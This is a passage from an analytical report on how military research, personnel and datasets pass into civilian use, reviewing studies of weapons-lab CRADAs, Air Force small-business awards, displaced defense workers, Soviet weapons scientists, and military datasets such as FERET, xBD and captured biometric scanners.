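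Republicans took control of Congress in 1995, and some of them questioned whether the agreements were "corporate welfare." Congress cut the fund that paid for most of the weapons laboratories' CRADAs, and the Energy Department made further cuts. Livermore had received $55 million from this fund in 1994 and had carried out almost 200 projects with industry, most of them small. Its officials had come to think that so many unrelated projects distracted staff from the laboratory's main work, and they ended most of the projects that had little to do with that work.

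A dispute in 1998 fits Cohen and Noll's prediction about angry competitors. Livermore and a small Alabama company each held a patent on low-power radar, and the patent office agreed to reexamine the patents. Before the office held a hearing, an Alabama congressman asked three committees to investigate Livermore's technology transfer. He also proposed a law to restrict the laboratories' future work with companies.

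Since politics caused much of the decline, the falling number of agreements says little about whether they were useful.

### Patents from the Energy Department laboratories

In *Privatizing R&D* (1999), an earlier version of their study, Jaffe and Lerner examined 23 contractor-run Energy Department laboratories, including the three weapons laboratories, to find out whether the laws of the 1980s had worked. They used contract numbers and inventors' addresses to trace 3,185 of the 6,479 patents in a department database to a particular laboratory. They judged that another 1,771 came from one of the laboratories but could not tell which, and they left out the rest.

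A laboratory can increase its patent count by patenting trivial inventions, so Jaffe and Lerner also measured quality. An important patent tends to attract citations from later patents, but how many depends on its field and age. They therefore compared each laboratory's patents with similar ones:

normalized citations = C/P − E

Here C is the number of citations to a laboratory's patents, P is the number of those patents, and E is the average number of citations for patents from the same fields and years. If a laboratory's patents averaged four citations and similar patents averaged five, its score would be −1.

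The laboratories filed about 200 successful patent applications in 1981 and more than 450 in 1993, even though their research budgets shrank in real terms. In the early 1980s they produced far fewer patents per research dollar than universities, but by 1993 the two were about equal. Universities also patented more, though the quality of their patents dropped. The citation scores of the laboratories' patents started slightly below average and stayed level or rose a little.

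The comparison with universities makes the laboratories look somewhat better than it should, because universities did more basic science, which is less likely to lead to a patent. Basic science made up about two-thirds of university research, compared with just over 40 percent of research at federal laboratories of this kind.

It is also unclear how much more technology was leaving the laboratories. Since at least the 1960s, Livermore had worked informally with makers of lasers and computers because buying equipment was often more efficient than building it. Many of the resulting inventions reached civilian products, but Livermore made almost no effort to patent them. Some of the later increase in patents may therefore have come from patenting inventions that would have reached industry anyway. The steady citation scores suggest only that the laboratories weren't raising their totals by filing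 worthless patents.

The comparison between laboratories is the most relevant result for military AI. Laboratories that spent a larger share of their budget on national security signed fewer CRADAs, even after Jaffe and Lerner adjusted for differences in research spending. They also seemed to produce fewer patents, but that difference was not statistically significant. Their patents drew about as many citations as those of other laboratories. Defense work seems to have limited what a laboratory had to offer companies, or what it was willing to offer, without making its published inventions less useful. With only 23 laboratories, the study can't determine whether they had less to offer or were less willing to offer it.

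University-run laboratories had almost twice as many patents as otherwise similar ones, perhaps because universities had experience with licensing. Laboratories that had recently changed contractors, or were about to, signed more cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs).

The Idaho laboratory, which tested reactors for Navy ships, shows how a new contractor could increase technology transfer. When Lockheed took over in 1994, it gave up several million dollars in management fees in exchange for a share of the laboratory's license income, starting at 20 percent. In fiscal 1997, Idaho produced 7 of the 19 companies spun out of the Energy Department's contractor-run laboratories. By then, Lockheed had earned only about $130,000 from its share, far less than the fees it had given up.

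### What companies gained

*The Influence of Federal Laboratory R&D on Industrial Research* (Adams, Chiang and Jensen, 2000) examines the companies that worked with federal laboratories, whereas Jaffe and Lerner studied the laboratories themselves. The journal version (Adams, Chiang and Jensen, 2003) covers 220 industrial research laboratories owned by 115 firms in chemicals, machinery, electrical equipment and motor vehicles. Adams and colleagues asked research managers how important CRADAs and other links with federal laboratories were to them.

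Cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) were more strongly associated with patenting than any other link between industrial and federal laboratories. Industrial laboratories whose managers rated CRADAs as important patented more and spent more of their own money on research. Without that influence, patenting stayed about the same, and only federally funded research grew. Adams and colleagues think this is because a CRADA requires effort from both sides. According to Mowery, the association was much stronger at firms that were not government contractors.

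This survey does not prove that CRADAs work, for two reasons. It measured managers' opinions of CRADAs, not how many each company had signed or how many had failed. A manager will naturally call an agreement important if it led to patents but not if it produced nothing. The sample also included only publicly traded companies with their own research laboratories, so it left out most start-ups.

A study by Barry Bozeman and Michael Crow, which Mowery summarizes, was less encouraging. They examined more than 330 joint projects and other dealings between companies and 27 large federal laboratories. CRADAs were considerably less likely than other arrangements to lead to a commercial product, and the age of the projects did not explain the difference. Bozeman and Crow suspected that political pressure to sign more agreements had produced many weak ones. Both studies could be right, since a good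 CRADA may help a company a great deal even if the average one achieves little.

### Five agreements at Livermore

Ham and Mowery (1998), in *Improving the effectiveness of public-private R&D collaboration*, looked at why some cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) went better than others. They interviewed laboratory and company staff about five CRADAs at Livermore in 1994-95. Each involved a single company, and they ranged from less than $1 million to more than $20 million.

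Several of the projects ran into trouble before they started. The Energy Department required a review at the laboratory, another at headquarters and then negotiations over the contract and the work. Most Livermore teams could not begin until they had final approval. Some researchers and companies agreed informally on what to do and then waited for months, and the project's goals often changed in the meantime.

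Negotiations over patent rights added to the delay, often for little reason. Mowery's article *Collaborative R&D*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that most of the companies weren't particularly interested in patenting their results.

Several projects ran out of money as soon as the laboratory had demonstrated a prototype. The company then had to do the technically demanding work of turning the prototype into something it could manufacture, just as it lost the people who understood the technology best. Some Livermore researchers kept helping without any budget for it.

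Small projects had particular difficulty, partly because Livermore's overhead charges were so high that a small budget bought little of a senior engineer's time. One small company lacked the technical and management skills to set realistic goals, and its product failed commercially. Projects far from Livermore's traditional work also tended to go worse, because its staff knew little about what commercial users needed.

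The companies valued what Livermore offered. All of them said it had unique abilities and equipment, which in many cases they couldn't have found elsewhere. Those that benefited most had invested heavily in the relationship by moving staff between sites, traveling often and keeping in close contact. Smaller companies found this hard to afford.

Five cases are too few to show how common these problems were, and the Energy Department later changed some of its rules. The cases do suggest that owning the rights to a technology is only a small part of being able to use it. The same may be true of AI. A company that receives a model's weights from a military laboratory can run the model at once, but it may still need the developers to explain which conditions they tested it in and where it failed.

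### An agreement paid for by industry

An agreement that began in 1997 avoided many of these problems. Intel, Motorola and AMD wanted to use extreme ultraviolet light to print smaller circuits on computer chips. They formed a company that signed a CRADA with Sandia, Livermore and the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory. The chipmakers provided the entire budget of $250 million over three years.

Mowery thinks the source of the money made a large difference. When the Energy Department paid half of a project's costs, laboratory staff had a reason to promote their services to companies, including in fields they knew little about. In this project, the companies paid, set the research agenda, and could stop paying if the work went badly. The project was also large enough to attract senior scientists and difficult enough to help them maintain their skills.

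He was less sure that anyone would turn the research into a product, because the chipmakers did not want to build the printing machines. Nikon, a Japanese maker of these machines, stayed out after members of Congress objected to foreign participation. The Dutch company ASML signed a contract in 1999 and went on to build the machines that print today's most advanced AI chips. Research at weapons laboratories contributed enormously to civilian computing, but this took about two decades and much more investment.

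### Small-business awards from the Air Force

The studies of CRADAs do not show what would have happened without the agreements. A more recent study of the US Air Force deals with that problem better, but it covers research awards to small companies rather than technology leaving a laboratory.

The awards come from the Small Business Innovation Research program. The Air Force traditionally used it to request narrowly specified products, such as a coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. Officials worried that this approach attracted companies that depended on a series of small awards, and that the large contractors were falling behind. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* reports that in 1976 the major contractors produced about 15 percent more innovations than similar civilian firms, as measured by patents and citations. By 2019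 they produced 15 to 40 percent fewer.

In 2018 the Air Force added open calls, in which a company could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of competition. Its main sample was 2,283 companies that had applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the program before.

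Winners and losers usually differ in ways that have nothing to do with the award, because better companies are more likely to win. Howell and colleagues dealt with this by using the cutoff for funding. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the available budget determined how many proposals won. A company just above the cutoff should be much like one just below it, so a large difference in what happens to them afterward is probably due to the award. This method is known as a regression discontinuity design. In simplified form, they estimated:

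Y = β₁ × Award + β₂ × (Award × Open) + controls

Y is an outcome, such as whether the company later raised venture capital. Award is 1 for winners and 0 for losers, and Open is 1 for open calls and 0 for specific ones. The controls include how far each company ranked from the cutoff. β₁ is the effect of winning a specific competition, and β₁ + β₂ is the effect of winning an open one. When the outcome was winning a later military contract outside the program, β₁ was −8.6 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and β₂ was 20 points, so winning an open award raised a company's chance of such a contract by 11.4 points.

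An open award also raised the chance of later venture capital investment by about 12 percentage points and the chance of a patent by about 9. Winning a specific competition had no positive effect on any of these outcomes. It seemed to make companies more likely to win further awards from the same program, but the evidence was weaker. The open awards did better despite being smaller, at about $50,000 each compared with $150,000.

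Open calls attracted younger companies and more companies from places like Silicon Valley, so the difference might reflect who applied. Howell and colleagues tested this in several ways, including by looking at 507 companies that had applied to a specific competition before applying to an open one. Among these companies, an open award still led to more military contracts and more original patents, but its effect on venture capital was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for company size, age and technology. The evidence that openness itself attracts venture capital is therefore weaker than the evidence that it helps the Air Force find useful suppliers.

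Venture capital is also an imperfect sign of civilian success. Anduril, which makes military drones and software, won its first government contract through an open award in 2019 and had received at least $756 million in contracts by the end of 2023. It is a great success by the study's measures, but it is a defense company that hasn't moved into civilian markets. Jason Rathje, one of the study's four writers, worked for the Air Force, although the study's design leaves less room for favorable judgment than a survey of award winners would.

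The study does not report results for AI companies separately, and the awards predate the current AI boom. Still, its findings probably apply to many AI start-ups. Open awards had a larger effect on military contracts among companies outside aerospace and defense, which suggests the approach works well for technologies with wide civilian uses. A start-up that adapts its existing product for an open call can keep developing it for civilian customers, while one that builds to a narrow military specification may end up with a product that only the military wants, much as Stowsky feared in the 1990s. An extra signal of quality may matter less in 2026 because investors are already eager to fund defense technology.

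### What the figures leave out

Even basic counts of inventions from cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) can be misleading. The National Science Foundation once credited CRADAs with all the inventions that federal laboratories reported. Mowery points out that the Energy Department's laboratories reported more than 900 inventions a year in the late 1980s, before most of those laboratories could sign CRADAs. Commerce Department staff thought that as many as half of all reported inventions came from work outside CRADAs. In *US federal laboratories and their research partners*, Chen, Link and Oliver (2018) still wrote that very little was known about the characteristics of CRADA activity.

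A larger gap in these statistics is know-how. The Congressional Research Service's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* explains that technology transfer can mean handing over legal rights or passing on skills from person to person. Only the transfer of legal rights reliably leaves a record. A survey described by the National Academies found that innovative companies most often got new technology by hiring skilled employees, buying equipment and using consultants. An engineer who leaves Sandia for a start-up may transfer more know-how than a dozen patents would, but none of these statistics count the move.

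Software is also hard to count. RTI International lists public software downloads among the measures in the government's annual reports, along with patents, licenses and CRADAs. A download count does not show who downloaded the software or what they used it for. It would be a particularly poor measure for AI models, because their weights are easy to copy. A company that receives a model privately may keep it as a trade secret, so there may be no patent to count either.

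None of these studies measured harm. They counted inventions, agreements, investment and contracts, which all rise as more technology is transferred. If a civilian product had caused an accident because of an assumption left over from its military design, the patent behind it would still have counted as a success. Jaffe and Lerner also did not examine whether commercial work helped or hurt the laboratories' other missions.

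The studies contain almost no information on whether anyone checked that a technology was suitable for civilian use. The Energy Department's reviews were slow and thorough, but the disputes that Jaffe and Lerner describe were about fairness to competing companies, conflicts of interest and competition with private business. Laboratories may also have conducted secrecy or export-licensing reviews that don't appear in the data.

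Some laboratories checked on companies after licensing a technology to them. In an interview in *Intellectual Property And Other Contractual Issues In Cooperative Research And Development Agreements* (Sagal, Slowinski and colleagues, 2009), Kenneth Freese said that Los Alamos enforced its license terms and had canceled licenses when working with the company failed to solve the problem. Those terms required the company to bring the technology to market, so a licensee could lose its rights for selling too little. A laboratory that released a military AI model on the same terms would have no reason to check what else the model could do.

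## Tracking studies: people who leave military work

An engineer who leaves a weapons laboratory for a start-up brings general skills, such as training a model on noisy radar images, and work habits, such as putting performance ahead of cost. The engineer may also know government secrets, such as which aircraft a particular radar fails to detect.

Economists usually judge skill by pay. If a new employer pays as much as the old one did, the skill probably carried over. Secret knowledge does not show up in payroll data, so researchers ask people what they would be willing to do, or rely on the few known cases, such as the US prosecution of former intelligence staff who worked for the United Arab Emirates. To study habits, they compare the decisions of people who served in the military with those of similar people who did not.

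### Laid-off defense workers in the United States

Defense-related jobs in American private industry fell from 3.5 million in 1987 to 2.1 million in 1996. For *A Just Transition?* (1999), Powers and Markusen wanted a national sample of the people who had lost these jobs, but none existed. The evidence on these workers comes from state records and local surveys.

The largest losses were in California's aerospace industry. Paul Ong and Janette Lawrence of the University of California, Los Angeles, used unemployment records to follow aerospace workers who lost their jobs in 1989. Two years later, half were jobless or had left the state. The records covered only jobs at California companies, so the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart. About a third had found other work, often in shops and services, and earned 33 percent less. Only 17 percent were back in aerospace at close to their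 old pay, according to the *Los Angeles Times*' "Chronic Joblessness Seen in State's Aerospace Industry". Despite their education, 41 percent of engineers faced at least 27 weeks of unemployment. Thomas and Ong (2002), in *Barriers to Rehiring of Displaced Workers*, also found long unemployment and lower pay among the state's aerospace engineers.

The most detailed study is *The Costs of Defense-Related Layoffs in New England* (1995), by Kodrzycki, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. It covers 5,001 people who had worked for defense contractors or as civilians on military bases and had registered at government centers that helped people find jobs. Among those who lost their jobs in 1992, 43 percent had found work through a center within a year and 63 percent within two. Another 28 percent had stopped using the centers by then, and hardly anything is known about what happened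 to them.

To separate the influence of age, education and the local economy, Kodrzycki used a Cox proportional hazards model:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the rate at which people who are still jobless at time t find work, h₀(t) is that rate for a baseline worker, and each x is a characteristic such as age. Raising one x by a unit multiplies the rate by e^b. This multiplier was 0.80 for each percentage point of county unemployment, so a person who lost a job when local unemployment was 8 percent found work at 80 percent of the rate of someone who lost one at 7 percent. At 9 percent, it was 0.80², or 64 percent. For workers aged 55 and over, the multiplier was 0.61 compared with those aged 35 to 44.

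Most people who found a job earned less than before. The median worker's new hourly wage was 82 percent of the old one, and almost a quarter took a cut of 40 percent or more. Professionals who stayed in professional work averaged 96 percent of their former pay.

The pay figures also give a rough measure of how much defense experience was worth to other employers. Kodrzycki compared workers of the same age, education, race and sex who had earned different wages in their defense jobs. If one worker had gone from $12 an hour to $9.60, a similar worker who had earned $13 could expect just under $10. New employers were paying about 40 cents of the extra dollar. The other 60 cents may have paid for a specialized skill that the new employer didn't need, such as a particular kind of welding. It may also have come from a strong union, long service or a generous employer, in which case no skill was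 lost.

### Whether the military past mattered

Laid-off defense workers in New England lost more pay than laid-off workers in general. Forty-eight percent of those who found a new job earned less than 80 percent of their old wage, compared with 32 percent in national surveys. But the national surveys covered people who lost their jobs in the 1980s, whereas the New England figure comes from the region's worst recession since the Great Depression. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of defense work from that of the recession.

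*Special government assistance to defense-dependent industry workers* makes a better comparison because it uses administrative records on workers from the same state. Some Californian aerospace workers suffered badly, but overall they fared much the same as people who had made other durable goods, such as cars and machinery. This suggests that most of the hardship came from losing a factory job in a bad economy, and that having done military work added little.

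Both that study and RAND's *Life After Cutbacks*, which made a similar comparison, argued that the finding undermined the case for special help for defense workers. Powers and Markusen accepted that the outcomes were similar but concluded that all laid-off manufacturing workers needed more individual help. They gave the example of Electric Boat, a submarine builder in Connecticut. After it cut its production staff from more than 8,000 to fewer than 2,000, a nearby casino became the largest single employer of its former workers.

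Skills such as welding submarine hulls were of little use to a casino, but other local employers could use them. A survey by unions and a local agency found that many Connecticut companies were short of skilled manufacturing and technical workers. Neither the shipyard workers nor these companies had recognized that the workers' skills were transferable. The unions and the agency helped the workers describe their experience in terms the companies understood, and some workers needed only a short course in computer-controlled machining or fiber optics.

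Wage losses from the 1990s are probably a poor guide to what an AI engineer would earn after leaving a defense company by choice during a boom. New employers may still have trouble recognizing the engineer's skills, especially if secrecy rules prevent the engineer from describing past work.

These studies recorded jobs and pay, but not how people worked after they moved. Kodrzycki came closest to describing work habits, reporting that staff at the job centers said engineers were reluctant to move into commercial work with "less exact standards" because they felt it would waste their talents. This account is secondhand and describes people who had not yet moved, but it fits the complaint that defense firms cared too much about performance and too little about cost.

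### Keeping Soviet weapons scientists at home

Governments worried much more about secret knowledge when the Soviet Union collapsed. State funding for Russian science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994. By 1996, staff at the country's second-largest nuclear research center had gone unpaid for more than five months and were "close to starvation," according to PONARS Eurasia, an academic network. The Arms Control Association describes the fear that scientists in this position would sell their skills to Iran or North Korea.

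The United States, Russia and other governments responded in part by establishing the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow in 1992, and it grew to twelve member countries and the European Union, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates*. Teams at weapons institutes proposed civilian research projects, and member governments chose which ones to pay for. The center paid the scientists directly so their institutes could not keep the money.

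The scientists stayed at their institutes and usually worked on these projects only part of the time. This let the center reach many people at low cost, but a scientist could spend part of the week on civilian research and the rest on weapons. So the program could keep someone from emigrating without moving them out of weapons work.

About 300 former scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organization, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries suspected of wanting such weapons. Igor Domaradskij, a former director at one of the organization's institutes, wrote in a memoir that he was so desperate for work in 1992 that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow.

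Even a complete list of emigrants would have missed some of the danger, because foreign specialists could come to the former Soviet Union and learn about weapons there (Parrish and Robinson, 2000). In July 1998, the Russian government closed a training program for Iranian students at a technical university in St. Petersburg on national security grounds.

An employment record shows where someone worked, but not what that person knew or later told anyone. Vyacheslav Danilenko, for example, worked for three decades at a leading Soviet nuclear weapons institute, and in 2011 he faced allegations that he had helped Iran's nuclear program. The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) reports that he denied it and said his work at the institute had not been connected to nuclear weapons.

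### The survey of Russian scientists

The PONARS Eurasia memo *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* noted that a decade after these programs began, there was still no good evidence that they worked. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) tried to provide some by surveying more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes in 2002-03. Half had received a Western grant, 12 percent had applied for one without success, and 38 percent had never applied.

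Twenty-one percent of the Russian scientists surveyed said they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work. The figure was 12 percent among those who had received a Western grant and 25 percent among the others. Ball concluded that "the programs work," according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture on the survey. The published figures don't quite fit together, since two equal groups at 12 and 25 percent would average 18.5 percent, not 21, and the summary doesn't explain the difference.

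Scientists who had done weapons research were no more or less willing to go than those who had not. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing. Most respondents approved of controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad, so many saw the danger.

The sample left out nuclear weapons designers, the people governments worried about most, because the Ministry of Atomic Energy refused to let the researchers into its institutes. The researchers instead surveyed scientists elsewhere whose fields could be relevant to weapons. The survey overstates the true risk if the weapons designers were more loyal than these scientists or more closely watched by the authorities, and understates it if they were poorer and their knowledge was in greater demand from foreign governments.

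The survey is also better evidence of who might be tempted than of how many would go. Scientists who tell an interviewer they would consider a job in Iran may never look for one, and those who already have an offer have good reason to lie.

### Did the grants make the difference?

Ball and Gerber's comparison does not prove that grants made scientists less willing to leave. Scientists who won Western grants had probably published more and had more Western contacts to begin with. Someone who disliked the West might never have applied and might also have been more open to working in Iran. Either could produce the gap between 12 and 25 percent even if the grants had no effect.

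This explanation is somewhat weaker because recipients of Western grants were also less willing to go than scientists who had received only Russian grants. Both groups had won funding, so ability alone is unlikely to account for the difference, though attitudes toward the West still could. The science center paid for the survey and Ball worked at Livermore, so neither was disinterested.

A different grant program provides a stronger test. In 1993 the financier George Soros paid $500 each, about a year's salary, to more than 26,000 scientists from the former Soviet Union. Applicants needed at least three articles in qualifying journals since 1988, so someone whose third most recent article appeared in 1987 did not qualify. Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, compared scientists on either side of this cutoff, much as Howell and colleagues later did with Air Force awards.

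Not everyone who qualified applied, so crossing the line raised the chance of getting a grant by only about 15 percentage points. Scientists just over the line published about 0.4 more articles between 1994 and 1997 than those just under it. If the grant caused the whole difference, its effect on each person who received it because of the rule was:

0.4 / 0.15 ≈ 2.7 articles

Ganguli's main estimate for the same period was lower, at 1.9 articles, but scientists just below the line published only 1.7 on average. The grant also raised the share of scientists still publishing in 1998-2002 by 40 percentage points, from 50 percent. The journal version, *Saving Soviet Science* (2017), confirms that the grants more than doubled publications for scientists near the line and kept more of them in science.

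The grant's effect on emigration was not statistically significant across the whole sample, but in Moscow it cut emigration by 32 percentage points among scientists who kept publishing. A second grant, of $1,000 for the research teams of the best scientists, seems to have made emigration more likely, perhaps because it helped them stay productive enough to attract foreign employers.

This is good evidence that a small amount of money can keep scientists in research when they have almost no other income, but much weaker evidence about weapons knowledge. The grants went to basic scientists, and many of those who left Russia in these years went to the United States, Israel or Europe. Ganguli identified emigrants by the foreign addresses on their articles, and a scientist who joined a secret weapons program would be unlikely to publish any.

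Ganguli also studied what emigrants brought with them by identifying when Russian scientists first published from an American city and examining American citations to Soviet-era papers (FREE Policy Briefs, 2014). Ganguli found that emigrants in the life sciences and chemistry did more to spread ideas in the United States than those in physics and mathematics. The method can show that people carry knowledge across a border, but only if that knowledge was published.

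The Russian programs are only a partial model for AI. They rested on the assumption that scientists would be tempted only if they were poor, and would have to travel to be useful. An AI engineer leaving a military program today may be neither poor nor unemployed, and could explain over a video call how a targeting model works.

### Habits and military service

Organizational imprinting is the idea that an organization or a person takes on features of its surroundings during a formative period and keeps them after the surroundings change. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe proposed it in 1965 to explain why companies founded in the same era often resemble one another decades later. Applied to people, it predicts that someone who learned to manage in the military will keep managing that way in a civilian company, which would be culture carry-over through a person instead of a whole firm.

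In *Military CEOs* (2015), Efraim Benmelech and Carola Frydman tested a version of this prediction on chief executives at large American companies. Those who had served in the military invested less, were less likely to be involved in corporate fraud, and did better during industry downturns.

Cautious or honest people might be more likely to choose to join the military. Benmelech and Frydman dealt with this by using birth years. American men who reached adulthood during the Second World War or the Korean War were much more likely to serve than those born later, whatever their personalities. If executives from these generations also ran their companies more cautiously, service was a plausible cause. But men born in the 1920s also grew up during the Great Depression, which could have made them cautious too.

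These results don't match the usual picture of defense culture, in which engineers spend freely to get the best performance. This may be because most of the executives had served as young men and then spent decades in civilian business, while the engineers at Grumman or Boeing had spent their careers on weapons contracts. A former officer running an AI company might have the habits of both groups, or of neither. The study measured investment and fraud, not whether companies tested their products properly for civilian use.

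### Unit 8200

Israel's Unit 8200 is the best-known source of founders with a military past. Gil Shwed served there before co-founding Check Point, which became one of the first large companies to sell firewalls.

It is hard to know how much of these founders' success came from their training in Unit 8200. The unit selects many of its recruits at about 18 from the country's strongest students, and some of them would probably have founded successful companies anyway. Veterans also know one another, which helps them find partners, employees and investors. A list of successful alumni leaves out the veterans whose companies failed. A better test would compare people who were narrowly accepted with people who were narrowly rejected.

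Such a test would still measure success more easily than habits. A founder who spent several years intercepting other people's messages may be used to collecting as much data as possible and rarely asking permission. That would be a serious form of culture carry-over in a civilian AI company, but how many companies veterans founded or how much money they raised is no evidence for or against it.

### Movement in both directions

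People also bring civilian AI skills into the military. In March 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 had built a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, using a vast collection of intercepted Palestinian communications. Reservists from technology companies helped supply expertise the unit lacked after Israel called them up for the war in Gaza.

The point of conversion from military to civilian use is hard to identify here. The reservists brought methods from commercial AI into an intelligence unit and could return to their employers when their service ended. Each may have come back with ordinary experience, such as how to train a model on spoken Arabic dialects, and with secrets about whom the unit was watching. An employer could legally use the experience but might have trouble separating it from the secrets. The reporting describes how the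 unit built the model but doesn't cover what the reservists did afterward.

The US military has started to formalize this kind of movement. In June 2025, the Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit called Detachment 201. They included senior executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI, who kept their civilian careers. A year earlier, Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board.

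These appointments show who moved, but not how they behaved afterward. To detect a change in behavior, researchers would need records of particular decisions, such as what data a team collected, which tests it skipped and when it agreed to delay a release. They would then need to compare teams working on similar products, some with former military staff and some without. Pay records and lists of appointments are much easier to get, but they can't replace that comparison.

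## Case reports: military datasets in civilian use

A civilian developer who gets a military dataset, but no engineer from the program behind it, may have nobody to ask why the team collected the data it did. Four cases show how much this matters: a collection of face photographs, two sets of labeled satellite images, fingerprint scanners on eBay, and Ukraine's battlefield video.

### What a dataset fixes in advance

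The people who build a dataset decide who is in it, and that choice affects every model later trained on it. Armies mostly record the people they can reach, such as their own staff, prisoners and travelers at checkpoints, so a model trained on that data may do badly on other people. Soldiers may have the legal power to take a stranger's fingerprints in a war zone, but a company that later obtains the prints does not acquire that power.

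The labels limit what a model can learn. If analysts marked every adult near a truck as "infantry," later developers cannot tell from the labels which of them were farmers.

Someone also has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. A detector typically produces a probability, and its developers choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. An army that worries more about missing an attacker than about false alarms will set the threshold low. If the army passes on the finished model with its settings, the civilian buyer also gets the army's judgment about mistakes, perhaps as a single number in a configuration file.

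### FERET

In the 1990s, the US Defense Department paid for one of the first large collections of photographs for face recognition. The Face Recognition Technology program, or FERET, began in September 1993 with the Army Research Laboratory as its technical agent, according to NIST, the US standards institute. The department's counterdrug technology program funded it to help security, intelligence and police staff recognize people. By 1999, the collection held 14,126 images of 1,199 people (Phillips, Moon and colleagues, 1999).

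The organizers gave researchers only part of the collection. *The FERET database and evaluation procedure for face-recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Wechsler and colleagues, 1998) explains that they kept the rest for testing. A company could not tune its program to the test photographs because it had never seen them, so a good result gave buyers useful evidence of how well the program worked.

The commercial program FaceIt came first in all four categories of an early FERET test: basic recognition, avoiding errors, matching pictures taken at different ages and places, and matching different poses. FaceIt was already on sale for ordinary Windows 95 computers, according to Laser Focus World's *Vision system finds faces in a crowd*, so FERET did not create the product. It gave the seller an independent result to show customers and the field a common way to measure progress. That was probably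 its main benefit to civilian companies.

The people photographed for the FERET collection must have known about the camera, because it includes profiles from both sides and repeat sessions on different days, but that doesn't mean they agreed to help build commercial products. The documentation is much better than in most military cases. The organizers published the collection's size and their testing method, and NIST still distributes a color version with restricted access, according to its *Color FERET Database*.

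Harm is difficult to trace to FERET, which contains photographs of 1,199 people from the 1990s. Face recognition has led to wrongful arrests, but developers train current systems on millions of faces from other sources, so a mistake by one of these systems is very weak evidence that FERET caused harm.

### xView and xBD

xView is a set of satellite images that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, helped to release in 2018. It has labels for more than 1 million objects of 60 kinds across more than 1,400 square kilometers, according to *Building Disaster Damage Assessment in Satellite Imagery with Multi-Temporal Fusion* (2020).

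A year later, a team that included two people from the same unit built the xBD dataset to train models that find damaged buildings. Emergency services usually inspect damage in person within a day or two of a disaster, which can be dangerous. In *xBD*, Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues (2019) hoped software could do part of this work from satellite images. They worked with several disaster response agencies and labeled 850,736 buildings across 45,362 square kilometers. The 22,068 images form 11,034 before-and-after pairs.

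xBD became the basis of a public competition, xView2, and has had a substantial impact on research into damage assessment, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). It is a mild case of conversion, though. The images came from a commercial satellite company's public releases, and the purpose was humanitarian from the start. The military contributed staff and backing more than secrets.

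Users of xBD inherit its builders' choices about how to label damage. Its scale has four levels, from "no damage" to "destroyed," and in floods the level depends on the building's surroundings. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) points out that water around a house counts as minor damage, while a house "surrounded by water/mud" has major damage. The two descriptions nearly overlap, so a sound house in a flooded street could fall under either. Grading a house by its surroundings might suit a rescue team looking for people who are cut off, but it would mislead an insurer who wanted to know whether the walls had cracked.

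A model could also score well by using cues from the neighborhood and ignoring the building. To test for this, researchers took single damaged buildings from images of a tsunami in Palu, Indonesia, and blended them into pictures of undamaged surroundings. Only one building in this smaller set has minor damage, the level where the flood labels are most doubtful, so the set provides little evidence about that level.

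The scoring rule contains a judgment about errors. Most buildings in xBD are undamaged, so a model that always answered "no damage" would usually be right. To prevent this, researchers calculate a separate score for each damage level, called an F1 score, which falls if the model misses cases or raises false alarms. They then combine the scores with a harmonic mean, as *BDANet* (2021) does. If a model scores 0.9 on three levels and 0.1 on the fourth, the ordinary average is 0.7, but the harmonic mean is:

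4 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.1) = 0.3

A developer who wants a high score must therefore work hard on the damage level where their model performs worst, even if few buildings are in it. That scoring rule is sensible for a competition, but a relief agency with two helicopters might care only about finding the destroyed buildings.

Benchmark results are also a poor guide to how a model would perform in a new disaster. *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset* (2024) reports that the 933 test pairs come from events that also appear in the training data, so a good score shows that a model can assess more buildings from disasters it was trained on.

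Nobody could realistically have asked the owners of 850,736 buildings for consent. The intrusion on their privacy is small, since each pixel covers about 30 centimeters or more and no face is visible. The more likely harm is a bad decision, such as sending help to the wrong district because a model misclassified the damage. The capability is also dual-use, since an air force could try the same kind of model on buildings it had bombed.

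### Fingerprint scanners on eBay

The next dataset reached civilians by accident. In 2022, members of the Chaos Computer Club, a European hacker association, bought six US military devices for recording fingerprints, irises and faces. They wanted to know what the Taliban might have learned from similar devices it had reportedly seized in 2021. The devices' storage was unencrypted and protected only by a standard password that anyone could find in the documentation.

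A US military device bought for $68 held the names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, more than twice as many as the FERET face dataset. The military had last used it near Kandahar, Afghanistan, in the summer of 2012. Most of the people were from Afghanistan and Iraq. Many were known terrorists or wanted people, but others had apparently worked with the US government or simply been at a checkpoint, according to The New York Times, as quoted in Techdirt's *Grab A US Military Device Full Of Biometric Data For Only $68*.

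A developer would be wrong to assume that everyone in this file was a suspect. The person at the checkpoint was in the database because soldiers had stopped them there, and they probably had little chance to refuse. Even if they consented to the check, that consent would not have covered a sale ten years later.

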